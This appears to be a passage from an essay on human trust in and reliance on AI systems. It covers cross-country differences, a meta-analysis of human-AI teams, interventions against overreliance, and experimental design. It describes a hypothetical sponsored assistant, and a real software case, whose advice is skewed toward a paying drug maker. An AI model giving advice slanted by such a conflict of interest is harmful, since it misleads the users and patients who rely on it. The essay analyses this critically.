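The figures are not precise enough to rank countries. A country's average depends on which systems researchers studied there and whom they recruited. People in different countries may also use a rating scale differently, so a 5 in one place may mean the same as a 6 in another.

A comparison of the United States and India found similar overall trust but different reasons for it. Americans who worried that algorithms overlook what is distinctive about a person trusted algorithms less. In India, people who were more familiar with an algorithm were more accepting of it. The familiarity account might therefore describe one population well and another badly, even if both report the same average trust in AI.

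Individuals within a country differ too. The same review found that personality, technological experience, confidence in one's own abilities and attitude to risk were among the most consistent predictors of trust in AI. Some of this variation has little to do with AI. In England, people's general tendency to trust automation correlated at about 0.45 with their tendency to trust other people. A person who trusts most people may also trust a new system before she knows anything about its record, incentives or values.

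### How well people and AI decide together

Trust matters in practice mainly because of the decisions it leads to. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments that had measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

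Two of the experiments they discuss show how different the outcomes can be. In one, people classified pictures of birds, and in the other they tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The last row of the table is an estimate that assumes people and the AI system made their mistakes independently, and that people never abandoned a right answer when the system agreed with it.

| | Birds | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
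| People alone | 81% | 55% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 90% | 69% |
| Cases in which only one was right, and people chose correctly | 86% | 60% |

The AI systems were equally accurate, so the difference must have come from the people or the task. People who classified birds seem to have known when to prefer their own answer. People who judged hotel reviews seem to have known this only slightly more often than chance, and would have done better by always following the system, which was right in 69% of these cases. This fits the meta-analysis, in which people and AI together tended to beat either alone when people were the better judges, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

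Someone who is good at a task therefore seems to be better at deciding when to take advice on it. This is a reason to doubt that people will catch the mistakes of systems that outperform them. As AI systems improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, as with the hotel reviews.

The meta-analysis found losses mainly in tasks where people made a decision. Gains were significantly greater in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, though far fewer experiments had tested these. A person editing an AI system's draft can keep the good sentences and replace the bad ones, but a person making a yes-or-no decision can only accept or reject the system's answer.

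Vaccaro and her co-authors also found that explanations and displays of the system's confidence did not significantly affect how well the human-AI combinations performed. Their search covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the systems were much weaker than today's. People still did better on average with AI advice than without it. That comparison is the relevant one for a hospital that won't let software dispense drugs alone, because it has to choose between a pharmacist with advice and a pharmacist without it.

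Sometimes advice makes people perform worse than they would alone. Everett and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and others in which people doing simulated flight tasks made more errors if they had recommendations from an automated aid than if they had none. They acted on bad recommendations and missed events the aid had not pointed out. People with the aid may have felt less accountable because they could share the responsibility with it. If so, one reason they relied on it was unrelated to how accurate they thought it was.

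### Information that separates good answers from bad

Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson compared ways of improving reliance on language models in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). Their 400 participants either answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated numbers from pictures. They answered each question alone, then saw a model's advice and answered again. One version of the advice included a disclaimer about relying on it, another highlighted the parts about which the model was uncertain, and a third gave the model's reasoning but left out the final answer.

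These interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. People accepted bad advice less often, but they also benefited less from good advice. In some conditions, they became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model.

Any disclaimer has this weakness, because it applies equally to every answer. Information can improve a person's decisions only if it helps her tell the cases apart. Suppose the pharmacist and her AI assistant disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions, and the assistant is right about 64 of them. The table shows how well she could do with different kinds of information.

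| What she knows | Her best policy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's overall record | Always follow it | 64 |
| It is right in 54 of 60 routine cases and 10 of 40 unusual ones | Follow it only in routine cases | 84 |
| Its maker profits from a drug that comes up in 20 questions, and it is right in 5 of those and 59 of the rest | Follow it except on that drug | 74 |
| Its overall record, and that it shares her priorities | Always follow it | 64 |

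Each kind of information could change how much a user trusts the assistant, but only two kinds improve her decisions. Long experience with the assistant doesn't help if she has learned only its average accuracy. Knowing about a conflict of interest helps if the wrong answers cluster on the questions the conflict affects, and knowing that the assistant shares her priorities helps only if the answers to some questions depend on priorities.

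Any of the three accounts can explain a person's trust in an AI system without her reliance on it being appropriate. Someone whose trust comes from familiarity may rely on a system well if she has learned where it fails, and badly if she has only grown used to it. Someone who weighs what she could gain or lose can decide which answers are worth checking, but she may misjudge how likely they are to be wrong.

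Everett and colleagues warn researchers not to assume that more trust is better. They cite evidence from experiments that people trust AI too much when making risky financial decisions and when telling enemy fighters from civilians. In those settings, if a feature raises trust, that could be a reason to remove the feature.

### When one kind of evidence affects another

People who use a system for long enough usually have several reasons to trust it. If Lee and See are right, this should make their trust steadier. Suppose the pharmacist gives her assistant 0.9 each for performance, process and purpose, and her trust is the average. After a bad week she lowers the performance score to 0.6, so her trust falls to 0.8. If she had based her trust on performance alone, it would have fallen to 0.6.

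The protection depends on where her other beliefs came from. If she inferred the assistant's method and purpose from its good results, all three scores rest on the same evidence, so a bad week undermines them all and her trust still falls to 0.6. To make her trust sturdier, she would need separate evidence, such as an independent report on how the assistant works.

Trust that survives a bad week can also be misplaced. She was right to stay at 0.8 if the week was bad luck, but if it was the first sign of a lasting decline, the pharmacist who relied on performance alone was closer to the truth.

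A good record can also hide a conflict of interest. Practice Fusion, an American company, supplied doctors with medical records software that also displayed alerts about patients' care. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. It had taken money from an opioid manufacturer in return for alerts designed to increase opioid prescriptions. Doctors who used the software every day could become familiar with its ordinary functions, but that gave them no way of knowing who had paid for one of the alerts.

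A record can mislead even someone who keeps it carefully. Suppose an honest assistant is right 92% of the time on every kind of question. A second assistant is always wrong on the 40 questions in every 1,000 where a sponsor's drug is not the best choice, and right 97% of the time on the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, the honest assistant gets 920 right and the sponsored one about 931. If the pharmacist goes by the overall record, she will choose the sponsored assistant, although it gives the wrong answer for every patient in those 40 cases.

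Here the calculation account and the familiarity account work better together than separately. If she knows about the sponsor, she can check the assistant's record of answers about the sponsor's drug, ignoring the rest, to see whether the conflict of interest has done any harm. If she knew only about the sponsor, she might reject an assistant whose makers had kept the sponsor's money from affecting its answers.

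A user's own interests can also change the effect of a system's morality. Everett and colleagues describe evidence that people seek out less moral partners when they have a strategic reason to, as when they choose a defence lawyer. They add that some people may find an AI system's selfish advice more persuasive than its altruistic advice. A person who wants an aggressive negotiator might trust a scrupulous AI agent less for that job but still prefer a scrupulous one to look after her medical records. If a study averaged her two answers, these opposite effects could cancel out, and morality would appear to make no difference.

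### What it would take to separate the accounts

Experiments that vary a system's performance and morality independently are a good start. Everett and colleagues cite such work by Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, which found that people see an AI system as more trustworthy when either its performance or its morality improves. This supports the view that moral judgements have their own effect on trust. But a more moral system may also seem more likely to serve the user, so interests could still explain part of the effect.

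To separate all three accounts, an experimenter would have to vary incentives as well. Eight groups of participants could each use a different version of an assistant, which would be right either 95% or 80% of the time, put either caution or speed first, and come from a company that earns its money from either the hospital or a drug company. The experimenter could then see whether a good record makes people overlook the drug company's money, or whether knowing about the money makes them doubt a good record. She should measure reliance as well as trust, by including some wrong answers and recording who accepts them.

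Most existing evidence falls well short of this. Much of the research that Everett and colleagues review measures people's attitudes only once, and many experiments last one session and change one thing. Short experiments are better for studying first impressions than familiarity, which takes time to develop. They also give participants little chance to discover a conflict of interest or see how a system behaves when its priorities clash. Researchers can tell participants these things in a sentence, but in ordinary life people might never learn them.

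Findings about AI may also become outdated. Everett and colleagues point out that the machines in older automation research, and even those in studies of algorithm aversion a decade ago, differ greatly from the language models people now use. When systems did one narrow task, researchers could reasonably ask mainly about performance. The small part that interests and values play in the older meta-analyses may reflect the machines of the time as well as the questions researchers asked.

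Another reason so few experiments combine the factors is that they need many more participants. Suppose a better record raises trust by half a standard deviation on average. By the usual standards, about 125 participants would be enough to detect this. Now suppose the experimenter wants to test how two of the accounts interact, by checking whether the effect of the record depends on who pays the maker. If the effect differs between the two groups by a quarter of a standard deviation, she would need about 2,000 participants, 16 times as many, because she is looking for a smaller difference and each group has only half the participants, which makes the estimates less certain.
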